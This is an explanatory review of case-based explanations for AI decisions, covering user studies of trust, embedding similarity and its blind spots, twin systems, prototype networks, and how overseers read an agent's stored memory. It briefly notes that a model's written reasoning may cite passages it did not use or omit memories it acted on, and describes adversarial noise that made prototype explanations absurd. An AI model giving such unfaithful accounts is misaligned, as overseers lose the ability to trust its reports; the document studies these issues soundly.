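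Binns and colleagues also found that the style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one, differences between the scenarios hid any effect of the explanation. Gates and colleagues may have found no effect of retrieval for the same reason. Each of their participants saw all four presentations but used only one of the three retrieval procedures, in a group of 26 to 33 people. The questions may have made no difference, but people who had tried both the form and the conversation might have noticed one.

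### What the ratings can show

Gates and colleagues did not define "convincing" or "trust" for their participants and relied on the words' ordinary meanings, which is reasonable when the question is what people like. The evidence on that question is fairly consistent for blood alcohol, where people were content with a single similar case.

However, the ratings are a poor guide to whether people's trust was justified. In the 2023 study, the system was right about half the time on a question with two possible answers, about what chance would give. All four presentations still scored above the middle of the scale, even on whether participants expected to trust the system's future decisions. Participants had no feedback, so they could not have known the error rate and could only judge whether each case looked like a sensible match. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) similarly reports that case-based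 explanations made people see a classifier's mistakes as more correct.

A high trust score for a cited case may not show that cases are especially convincing, because other kinds of explanation can raise trust scores too. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested rules, visual and language explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by trying a few and using the results to choose the next ones. All three formats significantly raised scores on a trust questionnaire. With rules, for example, the average total rose from 56.4 to 59.9.

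*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) argues that self-reported trust is unreliable and open to bias, and measures how often people relied on the system's advice. It tests explanations of how the input would have to change to produce a different outcome. Only those that gave a range of values significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and only when participants could see all the features.

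In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers from a system that retrieves documents before it writes, and they did not always trust the better one. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. When a chatbot attached citations to its claims about data, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate than they did without any explanation, and seemed to rate incorrect claims as less accurate.

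None of these studies tested past cases as explanations, so they can neither confirm nor overturn the early preference for cases over rules. They do suggest testing explanations separately on right and wrong answers, because an average over both cannot show whether people are becoming more discerning or only more trusting.

The results may also depend on who took part. About 90% of Gates and colleagues' participants had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, about 70% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 37% reported that they could write AI code. Gates and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other people. Three of the main studies of cited cases also used blood alcohol as their topic, where most participants could judge a precedent by common sense.

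The effect of an explanation probably depends on how well the reader knows the subject. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who knew how to solve a problem were most accurate when they saw only the AI system's solution. Those who could not solve it did much better with certain explanations, including a summary of the system's reasoning. Someone who knows how alcohol affects people can check a cited case about a drinker against that knowledge, but a parent reading about a similar baby has to trust that the babies are alike in the ways that matter.

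Gates and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from their finding about retrieval. If people are equally satisfied whether or not they see how the system found the case, then a system with an opaque measure of similarity, such as one learned by a neural network, may seem just as well explained. But these users may also fail to notice when the system has measured similarity badly.

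## What does a cited case explain when the similarity measure is hidden?

A reader can check a simple measure of similarity with a bit of arithmetic. Many case-based systems rank past cases by a weighted distance, which for numeric features can take this form:

$$d(X,Q)=\frac{\sum_a w_a\,\dfrac{|X_a-Q_a|}{\mathrm{range}_a}}{\sum_a w_a}$$

As before, $X$ is a past case, $Q$ is the new problem and $w_a$ is the weight of feature $a$. Identical cases have a distance of 0. For numeric features, the distance is one minus the similarity score from the earlier formulas, so the nearest neighbour is the case with the smallest distance.

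In an invented example, a man has drunk 6 units over 180 minutes, and the case base contains the cases of two men of the same build who ate the same meal. The range is 20 units for the amount and 300 minutes for the duration.

| | New drinker | Case E | Case F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount (units) | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Duration (minutes) | 180 | 120 | 165 |
| Outcome | unknown | over | under |
| Gap in amount, as a share of the range | | 0.05 | 0.15 |
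| Gap in duration, as a share of the range | | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Distance with equal weights | | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| Distance if amount has three times the weight | | 0.0875 | 0.125 |

With equal weights, case F is the nearest neighbour, and a system that copies its nearest neighbour answers "under". If the designer gives the amount three times the weight of the duration, case E is nearest and the answer is "over". Either system can support its answer with a true record of a fairly similar man. The records do not contain the weights, so a drinker who sees only case E cannot learn from it that a system with equal weights would have shown him case F and told him he could drive.

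A reader who has the weights can redo the sums and work out where the answer changes. If the amount has $w$ times the weight of the duration, the two cases tie when $0.05w+0.20=0.15w+0.05$, which gives $w=1.5$. The reader can then ask an expert on alcohol whether the amount deserves more than 1.5 times the weight of the duration on these scales. The verdict depends on the weights because neither past case meets the a fortiori condition. The man in case E drank more than the new drinker, and faster, while the man in case F drank less.

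### Similarity inside a neural network

Written records often have no columns for a designer to weight. A common solution is to use a neural network called an encoder, which turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The system then compares two lists by their cosine:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The cosine of the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Real lists are much longer. The encoder in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) produces 1,024 numbers for each text.

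Many language-model systems use this measure to look up stored text. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds them to the language model's input. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) uses the same formula to pick worked examples for a model to imitate. It also describes an older method, BM25, which scores a stored text by the exact words it shares with the query. A shared word counts for more if it occurs often in the text and is rare in the collection. A reader can check a BM25 match by looking for the shared words.

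Anyone with the encoder and the stored texts can recompute every cosine score and confirm that the system returned the top-scoring text. But none of the 1,024 numbers in each embedding stands for the amount drunk or any other feature a person would name. The cosine formula treats all these numbers alike, so the relative importance of features is determined inside the encoder, across its many parameters. A reader cannot look up the weight given to a feature, or find how much it would have to change to produce a different answer.

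The reader can still judge whether the retrieved text is accurate and seems relevant. If she can run the encoder, she can also delete one word of the query at a time and recompute the embedding. *Context-Aware Search and Retrieval Under Token Erasure* (2026) scores the importance of each query word by how far the embedding moves when the word is missing. To see which words affect the match, she can recompute the cosine with the stored text after each deletion. This doesn't require seeing inside the encoder, but it can miss a feature that several words express together.

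Such checks help because embeddings can miss differences that matter a great deal to people. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) inserts "not" into a sentence announcing that extra grant funding "may be available", and the cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.98. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which retrieval models had to rank documents that differed only by a negation. Most did about as well as random ordering, or worse. Another study it cites found that the similarity score of two sentences depended more on shared nouns than on a shared verb.

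Suppose a clinic searches its old notes for a precedent by embedding. A note that a child "was not feeding" could score almost the same as a note that another child "was feeding", though a doctor would treat the two children differently. A table of features would have a column for feeding, so the difference would count as a mismatch. An agent that searches its own notes the same way as the clinic could make the same mistake with a lesson about what not to do.

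### Explaining an embedding score

Opitz and colleagues sort the methods for explaining these scores into three families. One family reshapes the embedding so that its parts have meanings. S3BERT, for instance, trains separate blocks of the embedding to track aspects such as a sentence's concepts, quantities or negations. It gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76, with the shared concepts raising the score and the different numbers lowering it. This approach comes closest to the weighted distance, but someone has to choose the aspects in advance and retrain the model.

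Another family of models keeps a separate embedding for each word or word fragment. ColBERT, for example, matches each word of the query to the most similar word in the document and adds up the similarity scores. The reader can see which words were matched, but the pairs may mislead her, because each word's final embedding also carries information from the words around it. A strong match between "limit" and "legal" may depend a lot on the rest of both sentences.

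The remaining family of methods traces the score back to the input and divides it among pairs of words, one from each text. In one such method, the shares add up to the score exactly, but only after the encoder is adjusted. An approximate version works on any encoder. Both take a lot of computation because they need two backward passes through the network for each number in the embedding, or 2,048 passes for an embedding of 1,024 numbers.

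Opitz and colleagues conclude that no method in any of the families is guaranteed to be faithful. They suggest treating each method as a separate piece of evidence. Several methods, combined this way, have built the case that embeddings handle negation badly. This is sensible advice for a researcher studying an encoder over months, but it is less useful to someone who has one retrieved case and needs to know why it was retrieved.

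In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to explain individual matches. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a short label for the feature. The explanation of a match is a list of the labelled features that the query and the document share. To draw out meanings that a document leaves implicit, Cai and colleagues also train small networks to estimate the embedding the document would have if it were rewritten as a summary, as a statement of its uses, or as questions and answers.

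In one example, a question about Marx's theory of profit retrieves a passage on wage labour. An ordinary sparse autoencoder explains the match with vague labels such as "Detailed explanations of concepts", while Xetrieval lists "Surplus value and capitalist profit". Cai and colleagues then ran something like the deletion test, removing the part of the document's embedding that lies along the shared features and computing the cosine again. The cosine fell on all seven datasets they tried, and on average it fell further than when they removed the same number of features found by the ordinary method.

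This is better evidence than a plausible label, but the test removes the features as a group, so it supports the list as a whole and not each entry. The same language model also wrote the labels and graded how well they fit. In the Marx example, two of the three listed features, including the one about surplus value, were active only in the estimated rewritings and not in the passage's own embedding. A reader who assumed that the label described something the retriever found in the passage would be partly guessing.

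It may be possible to replace the hidden score instead of explaining it. *Latent Terms* (2026) extracts sparse features from existing encoders and scores them with BM25, as if they were words. This can retrieve better than the same encoder with its usual cosine similarity. A system built this way could list the features that matched and how much each added to the score, but people would still have to work out what each feature means.

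### Taking the weights from the network

Two older methods try to recover something like the visible weights in the drinkers' table. Both apply to a network that makes predictions from data, and both choose the past case using what the network has learned about what matters.

To find examples for their blood-alcohol network, Nugent and Cunningham first estimated which features mattered for the new drinker. They created artificial drinkers by changing one of his features at a time, either adding a little noise to a number or swapping one category for another. The network predicted a level for each artificial drinker, and they fitted a linear model to these predictions, giving more influence to the artificial drinkers closest to the real one. The size of each coefficient became that feature's weight in the search for a past case.

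The closeness matters because the network's function is curved. Blood alcohol rises after drinking and then falls, so a straight line fitted evenly to the whole curve could have the wrong slope at this drinker's point. A line fitted mainly to nearby points follows the curve there. For a man who had drunk nothing, the method correctly listed the amount of alcohol as the only important feature.

The method needs only the network's answers and its training data, so it works for any black box. Nugent and Cunningham prefer it to replacing the black box with readable rules or trees, which either lose accuracy or grow too complicated to read. They cite a 1998 study in which such a stand-in kept just 60% of a more complex method's gains. They also claim that cases help remove the trade-off between being readable and being accurate about the black box, which seems too generous. A cited drinker's case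 is always easy to read, but whether it is the right case to cite depends on the linear model, which can be wrong about the network like any other stand-in. Because the system varies one feature at a time, the linear model is also fitted without data on what happens when two features change together.

Still, the text accompanying the case ranks the features by their impact, which gives the reader a rough version of the missing weights. He could at least object that the meal ranked last.

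Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, generalise this arrangement as a "twin system", in which a neural network and a case-based system run on the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the case-based system explains them using feature weights extracted from the network. If a network predicts the price of a house, for example, its twin shows houses that are similar on the features the network relies on, with the prices they sold for. Keane and Kenny's survey found 34 papers on such twins, describing 21 distinct systems, the earliest from 1999. They note that a twin system works only if the network is reasonably accurate, the extracted weights faithfully reflect it, and the user knows enough to relate the cited case to the new one.

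Extracting the weights is the hard part. The simplest technique sets one feature to zero and averages the change in the network's predictions over the training data, so every query gets the same weights. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compared seven techniques, including a version of Nugent and Cunningham's and three variants of a new one that uses contributions. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its value times its weight, $c_i = x_i w_i$. If two drinkers have very different shoe sizes but the model gives shoe size a weight of zero, its contribution is zero for both, and the difference in shoe size no longer affects the comparison. A neural network has no single weight per feature, so the method estimates contributions with existing tools that trace a prediction back to the inputs.

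The steps are then as follows:

1. Train the network.
2. For every training case, estimate how much each feature contributed to the network's prediction.
3. Do the same for the new problem.
4. Find the training case whose list of contributions is nearest to the new problem's list.
5. Show the original training case to the user.

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) explains that a neuron can be very active without affecting the answer. Matching on neurons' contributions to the answer, rather than on their raw activity as is common, therefore favours training cases that the network put in the same class for similar reasons.

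To compare the techniques, Kenny and Keane measured agreement, the share of test problems on which the twin's nearest neighbours predict the same outcome as the network. They picked datasets on which an unweighted nearest-neighbour system does relatively badly and a network does better. They also removed the training cases that the network misclassified, so that any remaining disagreement would come mainly from the weights. The table gives their results on tabular data for three of the seven techniques and for the baseline, an unweighted search. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

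| How the twin measures similarity | Mean of seven datasets | Connect-4 (a board game) | Nursery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.911 | 0.812 | 0.790 |
| Setting each feature to zero | 0.944 | 0.849 | 0.966 |
| Local linear model (Nugent and Cunningham's approach) | 0.933 | 0.834 | 0.878 |
| Contributions (best variant) | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On images, the contributions raised average agreement from 0.849 to 0.996. On the table datasets, the local linear model did slightly worse on average than crudely setting features to zero, even though the linear model adapts to each query.

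High agreement between the twin and the network is encouraging, but two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, as two doctors can admit the same children when one goes by age and the other by breathing. Some of the agreement may also come from the method itself. When there are several possible classes, it computes contributions towards the class the network predicted, so the new problem's list of contributions already depends on the network's answer before the twin looks for neighbours. Kenny and Keane themselves describe twins as closer to justification than to transparency.

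Even so, a twin can help explain mistakes. In one example, a network read a handwritten 6 as a 0. The three nearest training images were all labeled 0 but looked like 6s. Someone who sees these images can make a reasonable guess at what went wrong and could check the labels in the training data.

### Networks that decide by resemblance

Prototype networks avoid the gap between the decision and the cited case by making resemblance part of the decision. The best-known, ProtoPNet, dates from 2019 and classifies images such as photographs of birds. It turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers $z$ and compares it with learned prototypes, each of which belongs to one species. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give the score for a patch and a prototype $p$ as

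$$s(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert+\epsilon}$$

where $\lVert z-p\rVert$ is the distance between the two lists and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The score is high when the distance is close to zero and falls towards zero as it grows. The network keeps the best score for each prototype anywhere in the image and combines these scores into a prediction. At the end of training, it replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of that species. The system can therefore tell a user that this bird's head looks like the head of that bird in the training set, and the comparison really did feed into the answer.

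Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a cited case explains something only if the network scores two image patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They tested both directions of this condition on three ProtoPNets trained on bird photographs.

In one experiment, researchers altered correctly classified photographs with noise too faint for a person to notice, chosen to make a given prototype match the wrong part of the image. In one photograph, a prototype of a bird's head had matched the head, but after the change it matched the bird's stomach with an even higher score. The network still classified all the altered images correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed that the explanation had become absurd.

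In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species, chosen at random, as low-quality JPEGs. They then showed the networks a test photograph from one of these species in both compressed and original form. The two versions look almost identical to a person, but the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply for the original, without any deliberate interference with that image. The networks had learned to rely partly on traces of compression, and the displayed patches did not reveal this.

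The JPEG result seems more worrying than the stomach result. The stomach result requires an attacker who wants a silly explanation and has access to the network, whereas uneven compression can happen whenever data come from several places. If one hospital saves its scans differently from another and treats sicker patients, a prototype network could learn the difference in file quality and present it as a resemblance between two lungs. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that anyone can spot a flawed explanation of a bird, but that flaws are harder to spot in an explanation of a medical image. Their paper is short and illustrates the problem mostly with selected examples, so it shows that the mismatch can occur but not how often.

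They found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate. Other researchers kept developing prototype networks. Later in 2021, one group reported that people found its highlighted parts more distinctive, but its paper omitted basic details such as the number of participants. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, object that prototype networks often lose accuracy and depend on one particular design. They instead brought the idea of matching parts back to existing networks.

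### Showing which parts match

One method marks the parts of a new image and a training image that the network treats as alike. It first finds the region of the new image that matters most for the prediction. It then searches the 50 nearest training images for the region whose internal representation is closest, ignoring regions that mattered little to the network's classification of that training image. It shows the user both images with a box around each matching part. In one example, a network had labelled a zebra as a fence, and the boxes marked grass and blue background. This suggests that the network had learned to associate such scenery with fences. Showing a whole training image of a fence might not have made that obvious.

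Kenny and colleagues also checked that the marked parts of training images matter to the network. They covered those parts, trained the network further on the covered images and measured its accuracy on new ones. With one version of the method, accuracy on bird photographs fell to about 46%, compared with about 62% when they covered random regions. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the gap was much smaller, at 66% against 68%. This is closer to a deletion test than anything in the work on twins, because the network had a chance to unlearn what the researchers had removed. But it tests many regions together, so it cannot confirm the region marked in any single explanation. The marked regions also depend on distance inside the network, which Hoffmann and colleagues found could differ from the similarity people see.

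In the user trial, 163 people looked at 32 images, 24 of which the network had misclassified. Each image came with the nearest training image as an explanation, and people rated on a five-point scale whether the label was correct. The researchers split the misclassified images into two sets of 12. One group saw boxes only on the first set, and the other group saw them only on the second.

Boxes had no consistent effect across all the images. Kenny and colleagues note that they would have concluded that boxes always raise ratings from one group alone, and that boxes always lower them from the other, because the images in one set looked more correct. They then singled out the images whose wrong labels people had rated as fairly plausible. One set had four such images, and boxes raised their average rating from 2.83 to 3.04. The p-value was 0.036 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change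 in one direction only. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Because the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the ratings, the result is better treated as a hypothesis to test in another trial.

One of the plausible errors was a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". The boxes drew attention to the lemon slices. Kenny and colleagues think people were right to become more lenient, and for that picture they probably were. But all 24 labels were wrong according to the dataset, and for a plain mistake like the zebra, a useful explanation should lower the rating. Kenny and colleagues report no significant drop of that kind.

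## Do cited cases help people notice wrong decisions?

An overseer is a person or institution responsible for checking what a system does and why. Much of the job is deciding which of the system's answers to accept, so an explanation that makes every answer more convincing is of little use. An explanation helps if the overseer accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones more often with it than without it.

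Her overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability $a$. The overseer accepts a share $r$ of its right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong ones, and whenever she rejects an answer she gives the opposite one. The share of her final decisions that are correct is then

$$a\,r+(1-a)(1-w)$$

If an explanation makes every answer more persuasive, so that $r$ and $w$ both rise by $d$, her accuracy changes by $(2a-1)d$, which is a gain whenever the system is right more than half the time. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. Without explanations, she accepts 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so she is correct on 56 + 10 = 66. If explanations raise both shares by 20 percentage points, she is correct on 72 + 6 = 78, but she catches only 6 of the 20 errors instead of 10.

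### Misread digits

Ford, Kenny and Keane looked at right and wrong answers separately in the two experiments of *Play MNIST For Me!*, with 349 people in all. Participants saw a handwritten digit, the label a neural network had given it, and three labelled images from the network's training data that a twin system had picked as the most similar. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the label was correct and that it was reasonable. A comparison group saw three labelled images unrelated to the digit, which is a good control because both groups had the same amount to look at.

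The network was right about 99% of the time, so the researchers collected its errors over several runs. All of them were near misses, like the 6 that the network read as a 0.

| Average rating of the label as correct | Unrelated images | Similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (165 people), wrong labels | 1.62 | 1.82 |
| Experiment 1, right labels | 4.67 | 4.73 |
| Experiment 2 (184 people), wrong labels | 1.24 | 1.40 |

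In both experiments, the examples made wrong labels look more correct, and the differences were statistically significant. The examples did not reliably change ratings of right labels.

That is the opposite of what an overseer wants, though the effect is small. Average ratings for wrong labels stayed below 2, so people still rejected them, only a little less firmly. Right labels already scored about 4.7 out of 5 without examples, which left almost no room for improvement. Adults who have read digits since childhood are also unlikely to need help with them.

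The researchers also varied how many errors people saw. In the first experiment, 3%, 30% or 60% of the labels were wrong, and people trusted the system significantly less at 30% and 60% than at 3%. The second experiment used 4%, 12%, 20% and 28%, and the 4% group gave the highest scores on several questions about trust. Judging by these percentages, each person in the second experiment probably saw 25 images, so 4% would be one error and 12% would be three. Very few visible mistakes seem to be enough to damage trust. The examples made no difference to trust in either experiment.

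The more errors people saw, the more correct they rated each one, with the average rating rising from 1.23 at a 3% error rate to 1.99 at 60%. People may become more lenient as they see more mistakes. The difference may also come from the images, since the average for the 3% group probably rests on a single wrong image, which may have looked especially wrong.

### Three studies or five?

*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three similar studies, with error rates from 3% to 60%. Examples again made errors seem "less incorrect" but did not increase trust, which fell as the error rate rose from 3%.

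The two papers very probably share their participants, so it is safer to treat them as one body of evidence. *Play MNIST For Me!* describes an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, in which people saw 24 right labels and 6 wrong ones and rated the wrong ones as more correct when examples came with them. That experiment and the two in the table make three, and together they cover exactly the range from 3% to 60%. The two papers also have three authors in common. The overlap is inferred from these matching descriptions, and the researchers do not confirm it.

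That evidence still includes some replication. The effect appeared in three separate groups of people, because Ford, Kenny and Keane excluded anyone who had taken part in the laboratory's previous studies. But the evidence comes from one laboratory and from tests that used handwritten digits.

### An excuse or a diagnosis?

There are two possible explanations for why examples make errors look better. People may see that other shapes like the 6 also have the label 0 and decide that the answer is reasonable. Or the same images may suggest to them that the network learned from mislabelled data. Ford, Kenny and Keane lean towards the second explanation, that people raised their ratings because the examples showed a model working consistently from bad labels.

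The results fit the excuse reading better than the diagnosis reading. If examples help people understand how an error arose, people should still say that the label is wrong, but may find it more reasonable. The researchers asked about both, and the examples mostly changed the correctness ratings. In the first experiment, examples raised reasonableness ratings only for right labels, and only in the group that saw 60% errors. In the second, they had no reliable effect on reasonableness.

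The study does not settle the question, because the researchers suspect that participants had very different ideas of what "reasonable" meant. The ratings also cannot show whether anyone worked out the cause of an error, since a person who understood the cause could also become more lenient. A better test would be to ask people to explain the mistake or predict which digit the network will get wrong next.

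Leniency is also the right response to some images, as it probably was for the pot pie labelled "lemon". Kenny and colleagues concede in that 2023 study that making wrong labels seem less wrong may raise ethical concerns, but they attribute the effect mainly to pictures that could plausibly have several labels. This defence works less well for digits, because the person who wrote the 6 had one number in mind, whereas the similar images are evidence of how other people labelled such shapes.

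The excuse reading also fits the fact that a twin system's examples nearly always have the label that the network chose, so wrong labels come with supporting cases just as right ones do. The reader can learn something from the examples only by judging how well they match the image, which requires knowing the subject.

### A script the reader does not know

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested how people judge labels when they don't know the subject. They showed 96 English speakers two sets of handwritten digits, one in familiar Arabic numerals and one in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. Each set had 12 right labels and 9 wrong ones, and every label came with three similar training images. Before each set, participants saw an average image of each digit with its name, which gave them a reference for the Kannada symbols.

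| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels that people identified as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels that people identified as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of wrong labels as correct (1–5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average rating of the examples beside wrong labels as helpful (1–5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Average time spent on a wrong label (seconds) | 15.38 | 15.43 |

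Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as judging a label right, and a rating of 1 or 2 as judging it wrong. They seem to have left out ratings of 3, because 96 people rating 12 right labels should give 1,152 ratings per set, but the published totals are 1,144 for the familiar digits and 1,097 for Kannada. If they also left out ratings of 3 for the wrong labels, then more than half of the remaining ratings of wrong Kannada labels judged the label right.

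The table suggests that people did not rush past the errors they missed, since they spent as long on them as on errors in familiar digits. They also found the examples fairly helpful. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two scripts, so an organisation that relied on trust questionnaires would not have learned that its checkers were much better at checking one script than the other.

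According to Ford and Keane, a reader familiar with a set of digits has a sense of how much each one can vary. She knows that a 2 can have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2, and that an 8 has a closed loop at the top. An example of a Kannada digit shows one more way of writing it, but not how far the shape can change before it becomes a different digit. Ford and Keane suggest giving non-experts information about this variation. A nearest unlike neighbour, here a similar symbol that stands for another number, might supply some of it.

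Ford and Keane write that the examples helped people judge right Kannada labels but not wrong ones. The results cannot support either claim, because no group saw the labels alone. People might have done better or worse without the examples. The study does show that three similar cases cannot replace knowledge of the subject.

Ford and Keane also describe a study by Dikmen and Burns in which non-experts made investments with the help of an assistant that was sometimes faulty. Those who were also told why a given factor matters to the decision made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and reported less trust in it. A case on its own may lack this kind of general knowledge. Ford's doctoral thesis, *Effects of Error & Expertise on Example-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), instead proposes an "Altered Neighbours Method", which adapts the examples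 themselves to cope with errors and with readers of varying expertise.

### When people have to decide

We can't tell from a rating of 1.8 instead of 1.6 whether anyone would act differently. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) measured what people did by asking healthy Dutch volunteers to imagine they had type 1 diabetes and choose insulin doses with advice from a system. The fictitious system followed fixed rules, and the researchers made its advice correct 66.7% of the time.

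One group saw only the advice, and another saw a rule. A further group saw the most similar past situation in which the same advice had proved right, and the most similar one in which different advice had. For example, the system advises a lower dose at 8 degrees. It cites yesterday, when it was 7 degrees and a lower dose was correct, and a day two months ago, when it was 31 degrees and a normal dose was correct.

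People who saw past situations followed the advice significantly more often than people who saw the advice alone, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. They had the highest average accuracy, but the formula above predicts a small rise from persuasion alone. If a system is right two-thirds of the time, $2a-1$ is about a third, so on a two-way choice, following its advice more often, whether or not it is right, raises accuracy by about a third of the increase in following. This result doesn't suggest that the examples helped people tell good advice from bad, even though one of the two situations supported the opposite choice. With only about 15 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

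In a separate experiment, van der Waa and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people understand the system. People who saw past situations were no better than the group without explanations at identifying the factor that had decided the advice, or at predicting what the system would advise next. Rules helped people identify the deciding factor but not predict the advice. In conversations afterwards, participants said the examples inspired trust.

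Two studies summarised in *Play MNIST For Me!* are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues (2020) tested 33 people with a classifier that identified tree leaves from photographs and was right 71% of the time. Some ways of presenting the examples improved "appropriate trust", meaning trust that matches whether the classifier is right. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2020), people estimated the fat in dishes from photographs with help from an AI model. They did better when they were given explanations, which in one version were four photographs of similar dishes.

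The leaf study comes closest to what an overseer needs, because it is the only one in which examples seem to have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The food study found a gain in accuracy, which persuasion could also produce. With examples, people followed advice on insulin doses more and judged wrong labels on familiar digits less harshly. Perhaps examples help when people can judge a likeness by eye but do not already know the answer, as with leaves. But Kannada digits also fit that description, and people still missed most of the errors in them.

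### Showing the evidence without the answer

Some newer experiments have measured how much people rely on AI advice when it is explained in text instead of by past cases, and persuasion seems to be a problem there too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who read an explanation in ordinary language followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without one. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without an explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that adding a neutral explanation to a prediction made people rely on the prediction more, with no effect on accuracy.

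*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support on puzzles. People who saw a language model's explanations recovered from 16.2% of its wrong predictions. People who saw the predicted probability recovered from 37.5%, but they also agreed with right predictions less often (75.8% against 84.2%). This comparison is descriptive. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

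*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people only an AI assistant's evidence and search results worked better. The study varied what the assistant displayed while people checked facts on questions where it was not very confident. With only the evidence and search results, people were right 79.3% of the time on questions the assistant had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. On questions it had judged wrongly, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no harm. The displays that people relied on too much helped most when the assistant was right and did the most harm when it was wrong.

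A case-based system could do the same by showing the most similar past cases, including any that don't support its answer, and withholding that answer until the overseer has made up her mind. This is an extrapolation from fact-checking, and similar cases with mixed outcomes might confuse people, as the counterexamples may have done in the drink-driving study.

An explanation can also show how the system did on the cited cases. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses a format that gives both the true label of each of the two nearest neighbours and the label the AI predicted for it. If the AI got one of the neighbours wrong, the reader has a reason to doubt its current answer, which she would not get from an ordinary cited case. But the participants who received these explanations were language models instructed to act like people in a user study, so the results cannot show whether a human overseer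 would notice the warning.

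## What can an overseer read in an agent's memory?

The people in the studies of cited cases judged one answer at a time. An overseer of AI agents has to follow much longer chains of steps, because an agent may take hundreds in one task, and a lesson it stored in March may change what it does in June. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that most reasoning about agent safety assumes that agents start each task afresh. On that assumption, an overseer only has to check that the current request is harmless and that the agent has permission for its current actions. If an agent carries memories from one task to the next, she has to check those too. They are often ordinary text, which is easier to read than an embedding.

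### From experience to action

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its online shop (an invented example). One day the shop's tests fail because the test database is not running. The agent starts the database and the tests pass. A month later, someone asks the agent to change the checkout page, and it starts the test database before doing anything else. Five steps lead from the failed tests to that action:

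1. The agent works on the failing tests, reading files and running commands.
2. The software saves a transcript of the episode, or the agent writes a note, such as "Start the test database before running the tests."
3. The record goes into a store, which may be a folder of text files or a database.
4. When the new task arrives, the software loads some of the stored records or searches for relevant ones.
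5. The model receives those records along with the new request and produces an action.

While the agent works, an overseer can read its commands, their output and any reasoning the model writes out, if the software logs them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that written reasoning is more text from the model, not an observation of the computation behind its actions. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a memory it never mentions.

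She can also open the stored transcript or note. The note is quicker to read, but it contains only what the agent wrote. If the agent had tried three other fixes before it thought of the database, the note would not show them. If the software later merges or rewrites notes, she sees only the latest version unless the store keeps the old ones.

A log of the fourth step can list the records the model received, but it may not show why the software picked them if it searched by embedding. Loading a whole file is easier to check because there is no ranking to explain.

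The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, determine how it turns its input into an action. In the example, the agent might have started the database even without the note, because this is common practice and the model probably learned it from the code it trained on.

Some research systems also store new experience in weights. Ding and colleagues describe TMEM, which adjusts a small set of added weights while the agent works, so that the agent does not need its whole history in its input. The adjustments leave no record to audit, and nobody can delete a fact from the weights as they would delete a row from a table. An overseer who reads such an agent's notes sees only part of its memory.

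### Transcripts and notes in current products

ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, keeps transcripts of past chats and short "saved memories", which are closer to notes. According to Ding and colleagues, who compared the public documentation of several products, users can view, change and delete saved memories, but deleting a memory and deleting a chat are separate operations. A user who deletes a saved memory may therefore still have the chat it came from.

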